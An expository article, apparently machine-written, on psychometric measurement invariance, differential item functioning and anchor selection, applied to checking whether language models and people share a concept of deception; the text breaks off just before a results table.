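# Choosing anchor observations to check that an AI's concept matches a human one

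## Concepts, items and anchors

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology and statistics that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as reading ability, depression or an attitude. Psychometricians ask many people the same questions and infer from the answers where each person stands. Comparing groups, such as speakers of two languages, is harder because the same question may work differently in each. They therefore use anchors, which are questions they assume work the same way in both groups, to put both sets of answers on one scale. Researchers now put the same questions to people and to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The problem is more serious here, because a person and a model may use the same word and agree about most cases but still mean different things by it.

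### Five messages

Suppose a researcher shows five messages to people and to language models and asks whether each is deceptive. The first is a plain lie about where the sender was last night. The second contains a quotation that the sender forged. In the third, the sender promises to repay a loan but does not intend to. The fourth is a white lie in which the sender claims to love a scarf they will never wear. The fifth flatters the recipient's singing. Nearly everyone calls the plain lie deceptive, but few people say the same of the flattery.

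Suppose the models say yes more often than the people do. They may be stricter but agree with people about which messages are worse than others. Or they may draw the boundary of deception elsewhere. A model might, for instance, treat kindly meant falsehoods much like other falsehoods, and so disagree with people only on the white lie and the flattery. A developer who wants agreement can correct a strict model by raising its threshold. Raising the threshold would not fix a misplaced boundary, because improving the answers on the white lie would make those on the plain lie worse.

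Researchers define deception differently. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts a model's output as deceptive only if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and if misleading the reader serves the model's instructions. A white lie told purely for the hearer's sake could fall outside that definition. Models may also judge this item differently from people. *TactfulToM* (2025), a study of how models understand white lies, found them good at catching a lie that contradicts a stated fact but poor at inferring one from the speaker's motives.

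Language models differ from one another in both ways. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, five times each. They split the variation in the ratings into what all the models shared, a fixed offset for each model (the counterpart of being stricter throughout), deviations of one model on one word (the counterpart of drawing a boundary elsewhere), and noise. The word-specific deviations accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for a word's association with gender. The split assumes that a model's deviations average out to zero over the whole list of words.

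### Why alignment researchers want shared concepts

Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has mostly focused on values. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that concepts come first, because an observer who ignores how a person understands a situation will misread what that person wants. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building that she does not know is unlocked, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who overlooks what she does not know concludes that she prefers the restaurant. In simulated mazes based on this example, a program that inferred only the walker's preferences was confident but wrong, while a program that also inferred how the walker understood the maze identified the preferences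 correctly. The judgments of 100 human participants were much closer to the second program's. The mazes are tiny, and "concept" in them means little more than knowing that a passage is open, so the experiment shows that the error can occur, but not how often.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of identical answers more directly. It cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. As long as every wolf stands in snow and nothing else does, nobody could detect the mistake from the classifier's labels. The paper connects this case to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "stage of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and all three fit whatever the linguist observes. Between people, similar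 bodies and shared experience make the odd readings unlikely. That presumption is weaker with a machine, so Rane and colleagues ask for a higher standard of proof than people demand of each other.

*Alignment Games* (2026), on people and AI systems working together, also warns that shared language can hide conceptual differences. Removing these differences may have practical benefits. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) of Google DeepMind report that reorganizing a vision model's internal representations can make the model more helpful, robust and reliable.

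### From answers to levels

Psychometricians call each message an item and whoever answers it a respondent. The construct is the concept or trait the items are meant to measure, here deception as respondents judge it. Psychometricians infer each respondent's level on the construct, written θ, from their answers. In this example, θ is how strict the respondent is about deception, not how honest they are.

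Item response theory is the family of statistical models that links levels to answers. The simplest member is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It works in logits. If a respondent says yes with probability p, the odds of a yes are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of those odds. Under the Rasch model

logit Pr(yes) = θ − b,

or, in terms of the probability itself,

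Pr(yes) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

b is the item's difficulty, the level at which yes and no are equally likely. Few candidates get a difficult exam item right, and similarly, only strict respondents call a difficult item among the five messages deceptive.

In this example, the difficulties for people run from −2 for the plain lie to 2 for the flattery, and a typical person is at level 0. The white lie has difficulty b = 1. The logit of a yes from this person is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, the odds are exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability is 0.37/1.37, or 0.27. The table shows the same calculation for all five messages and adds two invented language models. The strict model is at level 1 and has the same difficulties as people. The literal model is at level 0, like the typical person, but its logits for the white lie and the flattery are 1 higher.

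| Message | Difficulty for people | Typical person | Strict model | Literal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Forged quotation | −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| False promise | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| White lie | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

*Probability of calling each message deceptive*

On the white lie and the flattery the two models answer identically. Only the other three messages tell them apart.

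Calling flattery deceptive doesn't by itself show that a respondent has a wider concept of deception, because the respondent may only be stricter. Psychometrics treats the concept as the arrangement of items along a scale, and strictness as the respondent's position on that scale. A respondent who calls flattery deceptive out of strictness will usually call a white lie deceptive too, and a forged quotation even more often, because those items are lower on the scale. If the pattern of answers departs from that arrangement, strictness cannot fully explain it.

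The Rasch model supposes that every item separates strict from lenient respondents equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination a, a positive number:

logit Pr(yes) = a(θ − b).

Between levels 0 and 2, the probability of a yes to the white lie rises from 0.27 to 0.73 if a = 1, and from 0.12 to 0.88 if a = 2. Multiplying out the bracket turns the right-hand side into aθ + d, where d = −ab is the item's intercept. This form is easier to use when comparing groups.

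### When an item works differently in two groups

Psychometricians call the group that sets the scale in such a comparison the reference group. Here, people are usually the reference group and the models are the focal group. Impact is a real difference between the groups' levels. If all models resembled the strict model, the gap between models and people would be entirely impact.

The other possibility is differential item functioning (DIF), in which respondents at the same level answer an item differently depending on their group. The literal model is at the same level as the typical person but says yes to the white lie almost twice as often. The condition "at the same level" is essential. As Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, two groups can differ in their raw rates of yes on every item without any DIF, simply because their levels differ. *Measuring Behavioural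 Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares models' answers to the same items in Chinese and in English, but does not interpret the differences as conventional DIF, since the comparison makes no adjustment for an underlying trait.

In the two-parameter model, DIF can enter through the intercept, the discrimination or both. Write δ for the amount by which the models' intercept on an item exceeds people's, and γ for the corresponding excess in discrimination. The two groups then have

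people: logit Pr(yes) = aθ + d

models: logit Pr(yes) = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

and subtracting one line from the other leaves a difference of δ + γθ.

If γ is zero, the difference is δ at every level, and the DIF is uniform. For example, δ = 1 for the literal model on the white lie, so its odds of a yes are about 2.7 times a person's at any level. The gap in probability still varies by level. At level 0, the probability of a yes is 0.27 for a person and 0.50 for the model. At level 3, the gap is smaller, 0.88 against 0.95, because both probabilities are close to 1.

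If γ is not zero, the difference changes with the level, and the DIF is non-uniform. For example, if people's answers to the white lie still have a = 1 and d = −1, and the models have δ = 0 and γ = 1, the difference in logits equals θ. At level −1, a model answers yes with probability 0.05 and a person with probability 0.12. At level 2, the probabilities are 0.95 for the model and 0.73 for the person. Lenient models are therefore more forgiving of white lies than equally lenient people, while strict models are less forgiving than equally strict people. The two curves cross at level 0 in this example, but curves with non-uniform DIF may not cross within the range of levels that matters.

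Measurement invariance is the absence of all such differences. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition, due to the psychometrician William Meredith. In the notation used here it reads

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ) for every answer x, level θ and group g,

where F is the distribution of answers. Once the level is known, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a model adds nothing to a prediction of the answer.

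An item can show DIF without being faulty. In an exam, reviewers reread the wording of a flagged question. In a comparison of concepts, DIF may be the finding the researcher was looking for, though a misleading translation or an odd prompt can also produce it.

### Anchors and invariant items

To say that the white lie item has DIF, the researcher must already know that the model and the person are at the same level. This is circular, because the researcher estimates levels from the answers to the items. To avoid the circularity, the researcher picks an item as an anchor, requires its difficulty to be the same in both groups, and uses the answers to it to estimate the focal group's level. This use of "anchor" is unrelated to anchoring bias.

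Suppose the researcher uses the plain lie as the anchor, fixing its difficulty at −2 for everybody. The strict model calls the plain lie deceptive with probability 0.95, a logit of 3, so the strict model's level must be 1. At that level, the Rasch model predicts that it will call the white lie deceptive half the time. This matches what the researcher observes, so the researcher finds no DIF. The literal model calls the plain lie deceptive with probability 0.88, a logit of 2, so its level is 0. The predicted probability for the white lie is then 0.27, but the observed probability is 0.50, which is one logit higher, so the researcher reports DIF.

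All this depends on the plain lie working the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang therefore distinguish invariant items from anchors. An invariant item has the same parameters in every group. An anchor is an item the analyst uses to establish the common scale, the shared origin and unit that make the groups comparable. The forged quotation in the example is invariant even if no one uses it as an anchor. The white lie is not invariant for the literal model, but a researcher could still choose it, and it would then be a contaminated anchor. The calculation would still run without error, but it would produce the wrong scale and make the literal model appear strict.

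### Who counts as a respondent

When people fill in a form, each person is a respondent, but researchers have counted at least three different things as respondents when testing language models. Sühr and colleagues complain that this choice is often ad hoc. They argue that it needs a justification because an item's parameters are specific to a population, so researchers have to say which population they mean.

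Each model can be one respondent, as is usual in research on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), for instance, starts from the Rasch model with language models in place of examinees, then adds a term for each pairing of model and item, because models also differ systematically in which items are easier for them. The levels then really do vary from system to system, but the systems are hardly independent. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few originals. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that even models from different providers correlate substantially more with one another than with people in their treatment of abstract concepts. Fifty models may therefore amount to far fewer than fifty independent respondents.

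Models may also differ from one another along a dimension of their own. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. This dimension appeared across questionnaires on personality, empathy and emotion regulation, and it partly reflected how readily a model attributes experiences to itself and how far it gives socially desirable answers. A level estimated from differences among models can therefore be a different variable from one estimated from differences among people, even when the questions are the same.

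Alternatively, the researcher gives one model the same items many times. The answers vary because the model's sampling is partly random. Two hundred runs will give a precise estimate of how often this model calls flattery deceptive, but almost no information about discrimination, because the level hardly changes from run to run. Any conclusion also holds only for that model.

The third practice is to have a model answer in the role of many different people, or personas. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers who study the structure behind the answers usually vary the prompts in this or a similar way, because their statistics need enough variation. It is doubtful how closely that variation resembles human variation. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each answered 20 times in the role of each of 30 real respondents. On the item examined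 in detail, almost every model gave nearly identical answers all 20 times for a given persona, and its answers varied less between personas than the real respondents' answers did. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) placed personas on a Rasch scale calibrated on people. When 200 of them answered repeatedly, their answers varied only about a third as much as the scale implied. If a respondent has a 0.50 probability of saying yes to the white lie, repeated answers should be a mix of yes and no. A persona that says yes 20 times out of 20 does not fit that description, and its 20 answers provide little more evidence than one.

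### What certifying a shared concept would take

A model can match human averages on a questionnaire without sharing the human concept. On questionnaires with answers from 1 to 5, human averages tend to lie near the middle; Sühr and colleagues cite a reference sample with averages from 2.89 to 3.66. Such questionnaires word some items in reverse, so a respondent who always picks the same option also averages near the middle. Certifying that the concepts match would require measurement invariance, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats as a formal requirement for interpreting a difference between human and model averages as a difference in the construct. The invariance would have to hold for a stated population of respondents, on a scale fixed by anchors that are themselves invariant. It does not require equal levels. The strict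 model disagrees with people about all five messages but fully shares their concept in the psychometric sense.

The items would also have to include cases where the concept's boundary might lie. If the researcher had used only the plain lie, the forged quotation and the false promise, the literal model would have matched the typical person exactly.

Even with well-chosen items, invariance would be necessary but not sufficient to show that the AI's concept matches the human one. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), which studies models that stand in for human respondents, warns that people and models may produce similar answers from different underlying representations. In its word-association tests, the models' association networks had the overall structure of human ones but differed in vocabulary and local structure.

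## Why answers alone cannot separate a different concept from a different level

Without an anchor, a researcher can propose any level for the AI models, and some set of DIF effects will make it fit the answers perfectly. Collecting more answers does not help, because the problem lies in the form of the statistical model.

### Moving the origin

Take the two-parameter model with uniform DIF. For a respondent in the focal group at level θ, an item with discrimination a, intercept d and DIF effect δ has

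logit Pr(yes) = aθ + d + δ.

Choose any number c. Add c to the level of every respondent in the focal group, subtract a·c from the DIF effect of every item, and leave the reference group as it is. The logit becomes

a(θ + c) + d + (δ − ac) = aθ + ac + d + δ − ac = aθ + d + δ,

which is what it was before. The same cancellation happens for every respondent and every item, so all response probabilities stay the same. The focal group's mean level, however, has risen by c.

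Statisticians estimate a model's parameters by maximizing the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed answers. Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023) point out in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* that the likelihood is the same for every c, so maximizing it cannot determine c. They call the search for DIF without anchors "ill-posed" unless the analyst adds an assumption. A known invariant item fixes c at zero, because its DIF effect is zero and, since a is positive, any other c would change that effect to −ac.

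### Changing the unit

If discriminations may differ between the groups too, the unit of the scale is also free. Let a and d now stand for the models' own discrimination and intercept on an item. Multiply every model's level by a positive number s and add c. Dividing the discrimination by s and subtracting ac/s from the intercept restores the original logit:

(a/s)(sθ + c) + d − ac/s = aθ + d.

For example, with s = 2 and c = 0, the models' levels are spread twice as widely and each item discriminates half as sharply, but the answers are the same. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares this kind of mismatch to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometers.

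There are therefore two trade-offs, which De Boeck and Cho (2021) explain in *Not All DIF Is Shaped Similarly*. A difference between group means can look like DIF in difficulty, and a difference in the spread within groups can look like DIF in discrimination. If the models' answers vary less than people's, the models may be more alike in strictness, or the messages may separate strict models from lenient ones less sharply than they separate strict people from lenient ones. An item with the same discrimination and intercept in both groups would resolve both ambiguities, because equal discriminations force s to be 1 and equal intercepts then force c to be 0.

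### Choosing flattery as the anchor

Wallin and Huang use five Rasch items to show the danger of a wrong anchor, and these items can stand for the five messages. Suppose the models are on average as strict as people, with a mean level of 0. They judge the plain lie, the forged quotation and the false promise as people do, but they are more likely than people to call the white lie (DIF effect 0.6) and the flattery (0.8) deceptive. A researcher who doesn't know this chooses the flattery as the anchor, perhaps because people consistently agree that it is not deceptive.

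The anchor's DIF effect must be zero, so c is 0.8. All discriminations are 1 in the Rasch model, so every DIF effect falls by 0.8 and the models' mean level rises from 0 to 0.8.

| Message | True DIF effect | DIF effect with flattery as anchor | Yes from a typical person | Yes from an average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0 | −0.8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Forged quotation | 0 | −0.8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
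| False promise | 0 | −0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| White lie | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

*DIF effects in logits, and probability of calling each message deceptive*

The last column is the same under both descriptions. For the white lie, the true values give a logit of 0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the values based on the flattery give 0.8 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.4.

The researcher would report that the models are clearly stricter than people about deception and judge flattery just as people do, but are strangely tolerant of plain lies, forged quotations and false promises. A model's odds of calling a plain lie deceptive would seem to be less than half those of an equally strict person. The models would also seem slightly too tolerant of the white lie, though they actually judge it more harshly than people do. All of these conclusions are wrong. A developer who believed them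 might train the models to take plain lies more seriously, even though they already take them as seriously as people do, and would leave their judgments of flattery unchanged.

A single wrong anchor can't be detected from the fit, because the model fits as well as before. Using several anchors can reveal a problem. Wallin and Huang note that one shift cannot generally satisfy several wrong restrictions at once, so the model may fit badly. If the researcher anchored on both the plain lie and the flattery, c would have to be both 0 and 0.8, and with enough answers the poor fit would be detectable. Anchoring on the white lie and the flattery would be much more dangerous, because a shift of 0.7 is only 0.1 logits from the value each requires, and the researcher would need a great many answers to detect the misfit.

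The choice of anchor can change the findings just as much with real data. In *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, Zeileis (2024) analyzed a first-year mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two successive groups. The 13 questions covered the same topics in both groups but were partly different. When he anchored on the first question, almost all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. When he anchored on the tenth, only three differed substantially. Within each group, changing the anchor shifted all the difficulties by the same amount and left the differences between questions unchanged.

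The choice of anchor can also decide who passes. *A Different View on DIF* (Bechger, Maris and Verstralen, 2010) gives an invented example in which pupils at the end of primary school and at the start of secondary school answer three arithmetic problems. Two of the problems keep the same difficulty relative to each other, while the third, the subtraction 365 − 277, changes in difficulty relative to both. Half of the secondary pupils reach the passing score when the two stable problems are the anchors, but about 10% do when the subtraction is the anchor. Both analyses fit the answers equally well.

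### What the answers do fix

Under the Rasch model, a change of origin moves all the items in a group by the same amount, so the distances between them survive. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, built a test on this fact. They estimate the difficulties separately in each group, take the distance between two items in one group, and compare it with the distance between the same two items in the other. For items j and k, the contrast between the groups equals

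δⱼ − δₖ,

the difference between the two DIF effects. For the white lie and the plain lie, the true values give 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. With the flattery as anchor, the calculation is −0.2 − (−0.8), which is again 0.6.

A contrast of 0.6 shows that the gap between the two messages is different for models than for people, but not which message is responsible. The models may be harsher on white lies, more lenient on plain lies, or both. Bechger and Maris conclude that DIF is a property of pairs of items. They argue that testing single items for DIF leads to a paradox, because the same evidence shows that an item has DIF or that it doesn't, depending on the choice of origin.

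One example comes from a test for 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, some from vocational education and some straight from secondary school. Three standard methods all flagged the same four of six items for DIF. After the researchers removed two of the flagged items, the other two no longer showed DIF, but a previously unflagged item did. Comparing the items in pairs showed that the six fell into three clusters, sets of items whose distances from one another are the same in both groups. The two removed items formed one cluster, and the newly flagged item was a cluster by itself. After the removal, it was the only item out of line with the remaining three.

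Among the five messages, the plain lie, the forged quotation and the false promise form a cluster, while the white lie and the flattery, whose distance from each other changes by 0.2, each stand alone. Treating the largest cluster as the invariant one would give the right result here, but it assumes that only a minority of items have DIF. Bechger and Maris call this assumption an opinion that no data can confirm or refute. The largest cluster also depends on which items the researcher happened to include. If there were one plain lie and four white lies with the same DIF effect, the white lies would form the largest cluster and be wrongly treated as invariant. Sometimes no cluster contains a majority of the items. When two groups of 12-year-olds took the same 15 puzzles, one group on a computer and the other on paper, the puzzles appeared to form clusters of seven, five and three, though they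 looked the same on screen as on paper.

Contrasts are still useful for comparing concepts. If the Rasch model fits within each group, one reliable non-zero contrast is enough to show, without an anchor, that models and people arrange the cases differently. But this takes many respondents. In Bechger and Maris's simulations, fewer than 500 people per group were too few to detect even moderate changes, and fifty related models are a much smaller sample. Contrasts also do not show whether the models are stricter than people. De Boeck and Cho note more generally that looking at pairs avoids the arbitrary choice of origin but does not yield an estimate of impact.

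If discriminations can vary, the distances between difficulties depend on the unit, and only ratios of distances and ratios of discriminations stay fixed. For people, the plain lie is 3 logits from the white lie and 2 from the false promise, a ratio of 1.5. For the models in the example, whose difficulty for the white lie is 0.4 instead of 1, the distances are 2.4 and 2, a ratio of 1.2. Stretching the scale changes both distances but not their ratio, so showing a difference in difficulty takes at least three items.

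### When every item shifts alike

If all the items shift together, every contrast is zero. The strict model introduced earlier was at level 1 and had no DIF. A model at level 0 with a DIF effect of 1 on all five messages would give exactly the same answers. The model may therefore share the human concept and apply it strictly, or it may be no stricter than a typical person but understand the question differently, for instance by taking "deceptive" to cover anything that leaves a false impression. Bechger and colleagues state the general result that a uniform shift in difficulty is indistinguishable from a difference in average ability, and they trace it back to at least 1981. If discriminations vary across items, the shift is undetectable when every difficulty moves by the same amount, which makes the DIF effects proportional to the discriminations.

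For these five messages, the choice between the descriptions makes no practical difference, because raising the model's threshold corrects its answers either way. The choice matters for other messages. Suppose the sender of a sixth message gives the wrong train time by mistake. A model that counts every false impression as deceptive would call the message deceptive, but a model that was merely strict would probably not.

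De Boeck and Cho describe how the selection of items can cause such a shift. If a feature of the items causes DIF and all the items have that feature to a similar degree, the DIF appears as a difference in level. If the researcher had used only white lies and flattery, the models' harsher view of well-meant falsehoods would have looked like general strictness. More varied items can expose the DIF. In a questionnaire on verbal aggression, De Boeck and Cho found that DIF between men and women varied across items with a standard deviation of 0.436 logits. When they accounted for whether an item asked about wanting to be aggressive or actually being aggressive, the standard deviation dropped to 0.086. If all the items had asked about behavior, most of that DIF would have been hard to tell from a difference in aggressiveness.

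A shift common to all items can also hide a real difference. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine psychologists who have no rulers and measure height by questionnaire. One item reads "I would do well on a basketball team." A woman is more likely to agree than a man of the same height, because she pictures a team of women and he pictures a team of men. If every item invited such a comparison, men and women would give the same answers on average, despite the difference in height. The same could happen with a questionnaire on patience if people compared themselves with other people and models compared themselves with other AI systems.

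In their real data, the conclusion depends on which items are taken to work this way. On a 16-item impulsivity scale that 436 Dutch psychology students completed, men and women gave the impulsive answer about equally often on seven items, and women gave it more often on the other nine. Borsboom and colleagues treated the nine as measuring both sexes on one scale and the seven as comparisons within each sex, so women came out as more impulsive. By the shift derived above, a researcher could just as well anchor on the seven. The sexes would then come out as about equally impulsive, and the nine would have DIF. Borsboom and colleagues found nothing obvious in the wording of the seven items to explain why they would invite a comparison within each sex.

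Even a shift that isn't perfectly uniform can cause problems. Wallin and Huang list DIF that affects many items or runs mostly in one direction as an unsolved problem for methods that work without known anchors. A systematic difference in how models interpret a word could easily produce that pattern.

### Evidence from outside the answers

Outside evidence has to establish either that some item works the same way in both groups or how the groups' levels compare. Knowledge of an item's content can establish that it works the same way. Zeileis preferred the tenth exam question as an anchor because both groups had solved three linear equations that differed only slightly in their coefficients. In the arithmetic example, the content experts preferred the subtraction problem because both school curricula covered it, while the other problems required rules that many primary pupils had not mastered.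 Content knowledge therefore supported using the large cluster of items as the anchor in the exam, but the single item in the arithmetic test.

*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses a simulation to show how much it helps to know which items work alike in both groups. The simulation generated answers to eight items, four of which had DIF, from two groups whose true levels differed by 0.2. Over 500 repetitions of each condition, an analysis that required only the four invariant items to work alike recovered the difference most accurately in nearly all conditions. Requiring all eight to work alike mixed the item shifts into the group difference, as did using the conventional scale score. The researchers knew which four items were invariant because they had built the simulation, but anyone comparing a model with people has to argue for that choice.

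Random assignment can establish how levels compare. If a researcher randomly gives half of a group one wording of the deception question and half another, the halves start out equally strict on average, so a difference across all the messages must come from the wording. But nobody can randomly assign a respondent to be a person or a model. Research on gender and race faces the same obstacle, and *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) addresses it by studying the components of group membership that a researcher can change. In comparisons with models, these might include the instructions, the language of the question or the definition of the concept.

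Borsboom and colleagues proposed an experiment of this kind, in which researchers would present each item three times, once with an instruction to compare oneself with a fixed group, once with an instruction to use one's own group, and once with no instruction. In the deception example, a researcher could give both people and models an explicit definition. If the gap between them then closed on all five messages, a different reading of the word would become a more likely explanation than strictness, though not a certain one, because a definition might also make respondents more or less strict. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* states that analyses of such experiments normally assume the treatment does not change the relation between level and answers.

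Researchers can also study how respondents arrive at their answers. Wallin and Huang discuss interviews in which people explain how they understood a question, and records of response times and the steps people took. Interviews can uncover a misleading word or translation. Response times are harder to interpret, since a fast answer may mean fluency, guessing or lack of interest. Even if a group difference shrinks among respondents with similar times, whatever made them fast or slow may not have caused the DIF. A model's explanation of its answer has a further weakness, because it is another answer from the same model, and its words may also mean something different from what they would mean coming from a person.

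## Selecting anchors by statistical ranking

Researchers often have no outside evidence about which items work alike in both groups, so they use the answers themselves to choose anchors. They run provisional DIF tests, rank the items by apparent DIF, and use those with the least as anchors. Because the answers fit any choice of origin equally well, every such procedure needs an assumption about how DIF is spread over the items, usually that DIF effects in opposite directions cancel out or that most items have none.

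### The Wald statistic

To test one item, the analyst estimates its difficulty separately in each group and divides the difference by its standard error. For item j, with b̂ⱼ as the estimated difficulty, the Wald statistic is

tⱼ = (b̂ⱼ for people − b̂ⱼ for models) / √(variance of the first estimate + variance of the second).

If the item has no DIF and the scale is right, tⱼ lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95% of samples. Analysts who accept a 5% risk of wrongly flagging such an item therefore flag items whose tⱼ falls outside that range. A positive tⱼ means models say yes more readily than people at the same level. If the white lie has an estimated difficulty of 1 for people and 0.4 for models, and the standard error of the difference is 0.2, then t = (1 − 0.4)/0.2 = 3, and the analyst flags it.

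The analyst must first put the two difficulties on a common, provisional scale by subtracting the average difficulty of the anchor items in each group from every difficulty in that group. The anchors therefore affect the numerator of every test.

Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2013), in *Anchor methods for DIF detection*, demonstrate this with four politics questions from a German news magazine's quiz. They tested a question about the constitution for DIF by comparing people who had finished school in the state of Hesse with people who had finished elsewhere in Germany, using data from 9,442 people. The t statistic was −0.97, which gives no sign of DIF, when the anchor was a question about the voting system, but −7.4 when the anchor was a question that asked people to find Hesse on a map. The map question was much easier for people from Hesse, so anchoring on it made the constitution question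 look harder for them than it was. Averaging over all three other questions reduced the error, but t was still −5.8.

A test of all the question difficulties together does not need an anchor. For the Innsbruck mathematics exam, Zeileis compared the fit of one Rasch model for everybody with that of separate models for the two groups. The test statistic was 265, and anything above 21 would have been significant. So the pattern of difficulties clearly differed between the groups, but he had to choose an anchor to find out which questions were responsible.

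### Anchor classes

Kopf and colleagues treat the anchor class and the selection strategy as separate decisions. The class determines how many items the anchor contains and how the analyst builds it, while the strategy determines which items go in first.

In the all-other class, the analyst tests each item against all the remaining ones, for example the plain lie against the average of the other four messages, so no anchor has to be selected. In the constant class, the anchor has a fixed number of items. Four is a common choice, and the psychometrician Carol Woods suggested 10% or 20% of the test.

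The iterative backward class starts from the all-other tests. The analyst drops every flagged item from the anchor, recomputes the scale from the rest, and tests again until two successive rounds give the same result. Psychometricians call this purification. The iterative forward class, which Kopf and colleagues introduced, starts with a single anchor item and adds more until the anchor contains as many items as currently show no significant DIF.

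### Ranking the candidates

The constant and forward classes need a ranking of the candidates. Woods ranks items by the size of their Wald statistics in the all-other tests, smallest first. Other strategies use each item in turn as the only anchor and test every other item against it, which gives 39 results per item in a 40-item test. This takes little computation because the analyst fits the Rasch model only once in each group. Swapping the anchor and the tested item, such as the flattery and the plain lie, changes only the sign of the result, so there are only 780 different comparisons.

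The simplest way to use these comparisons is to count how many are significant for each item and rank the items with the fewest first. The count depends heavily on sample size, because few comparisons reach significance in a small sample, while even trivial differences do in a very large one. Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl (2015), in *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis*, therefore proposed replacing the fixed significance threshold with one taken from the data. In one version, the analyst averages each item's Wald statistics over all the single anchors and sorts the absolute values of these averages. In a 40-item test, the 20th smallest becomes the threshold, and the analyst counts how many of each item's individual statistics exceed it. A second version does the same with p-values. Both versions assume that at least half the items are free of DIF, because otherwise the threshold can't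 be expected to come from an item without DIF.

The 2013 report recommends the forward class combined with the count of significant tests. The procedure is as follows.

1. Fit the Rasch model separately to people and to models.
2. Take each item in turn as the only anchor, and compute the Wald statistic of every other item.
3. Rank the items by their number of significant results, fewest first, and break ties at random.
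4. Anchor on the first item in the ranking and test all the others.
5. Count the items that show no significant DIF, including the first anchor. If the anchor is shorter than this count, add the next item in the ranking and test again.
6. Repeat step 5 until the anchor is no longer shorter than the count, then report the tests based on the final anchor.

Fixing the origin uses one of the 40 item difficulties, which leaves 39 tests. Kopf and colleagues classify the untested item, the first anchor, as free of DIF.

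### Anchoring on everything first

All-other testing can be slow when analysts use likelihood ratio tests, which compare the fit of a model that forces an item to work the same way in both groups with that of a model that doesn't. A 40-item test then takes 41 model fits, while the anchor-all-test-all procedure takes two. In the first, the analyst forces every item to have the same parameters in both groups and estimates the mean and spread of the focal group's levels. In the second, the analyst fixes that mean and spread, lets every item's parameters differ between the groups, and computes a Wald test for each item. The items with the least evidence of DIF become the anchors for a final analysis.

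*Anchor Selection Using the Wald Test Anchor-All-Test-All Procedure* compares how accurately four strategies identify anchors, two using this Wald test and two using likelihood ratio tests. *The Implication of Wald Test Anchor-All-Test-All Procedure for Anchor Selection* (2021) also examines whether the quicker anchor-all-test-all procedure can match the all-other procedure. Both procedures start from almost the same assumption. Forcing every item to be equal across groups sets the average differential item functioning (DIF) effect to roughly zero, so any real average DIF is included in the estimate of the focal group's level.

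Some newer procedures replace significance tests. Lee, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning*, use information criteria, which measure how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. They first identify items that probably have DIF, then pick the anchors using a different criterion. Their statistical model lets item parameters depend on several characteristics of the respondents at once. In a study of AI systems, these might be the prompt's language and the AI model's developer.

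### What the simulations found

With real data nobody knows which items have DIF, so researchers judge these methods on simulated answers. In 2013, Kopf and colleagues simulated a 40-item test under the Rasch model. The reference group's mean level was 0.5 higher than the focal group's. DIF of 0.5 logits affected none, 15%, 30% or 45% of the items. In the balanced conditions, some DIF items favored one group and some the other, so the effects canceled out. In the unbalanced conditions, all the DIF items favored the focal group. The study used eleven sample sizes, from 250 to 1,500 respondents per group, which made 77 conditions with 2,000 simulated data sets each.

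The researchers recorded two rates for each of nine methods. The false alarm rate is the share of DIF-free items that a method flags, which should be about 5%, and the hit rate is the share of DIF items that it flags. With no DIF, no method had a false alarm rate above 5%. With balanced DIF, the all-other method performed best. Its false alarm rate stayed at 5% even when 45% of the items had DIF, and its hit rate rose from 68% with 250 respondents per group to 99% with 750.

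The table gives results for the hardest condition, in which 45% of the items had DIF in the same direction.

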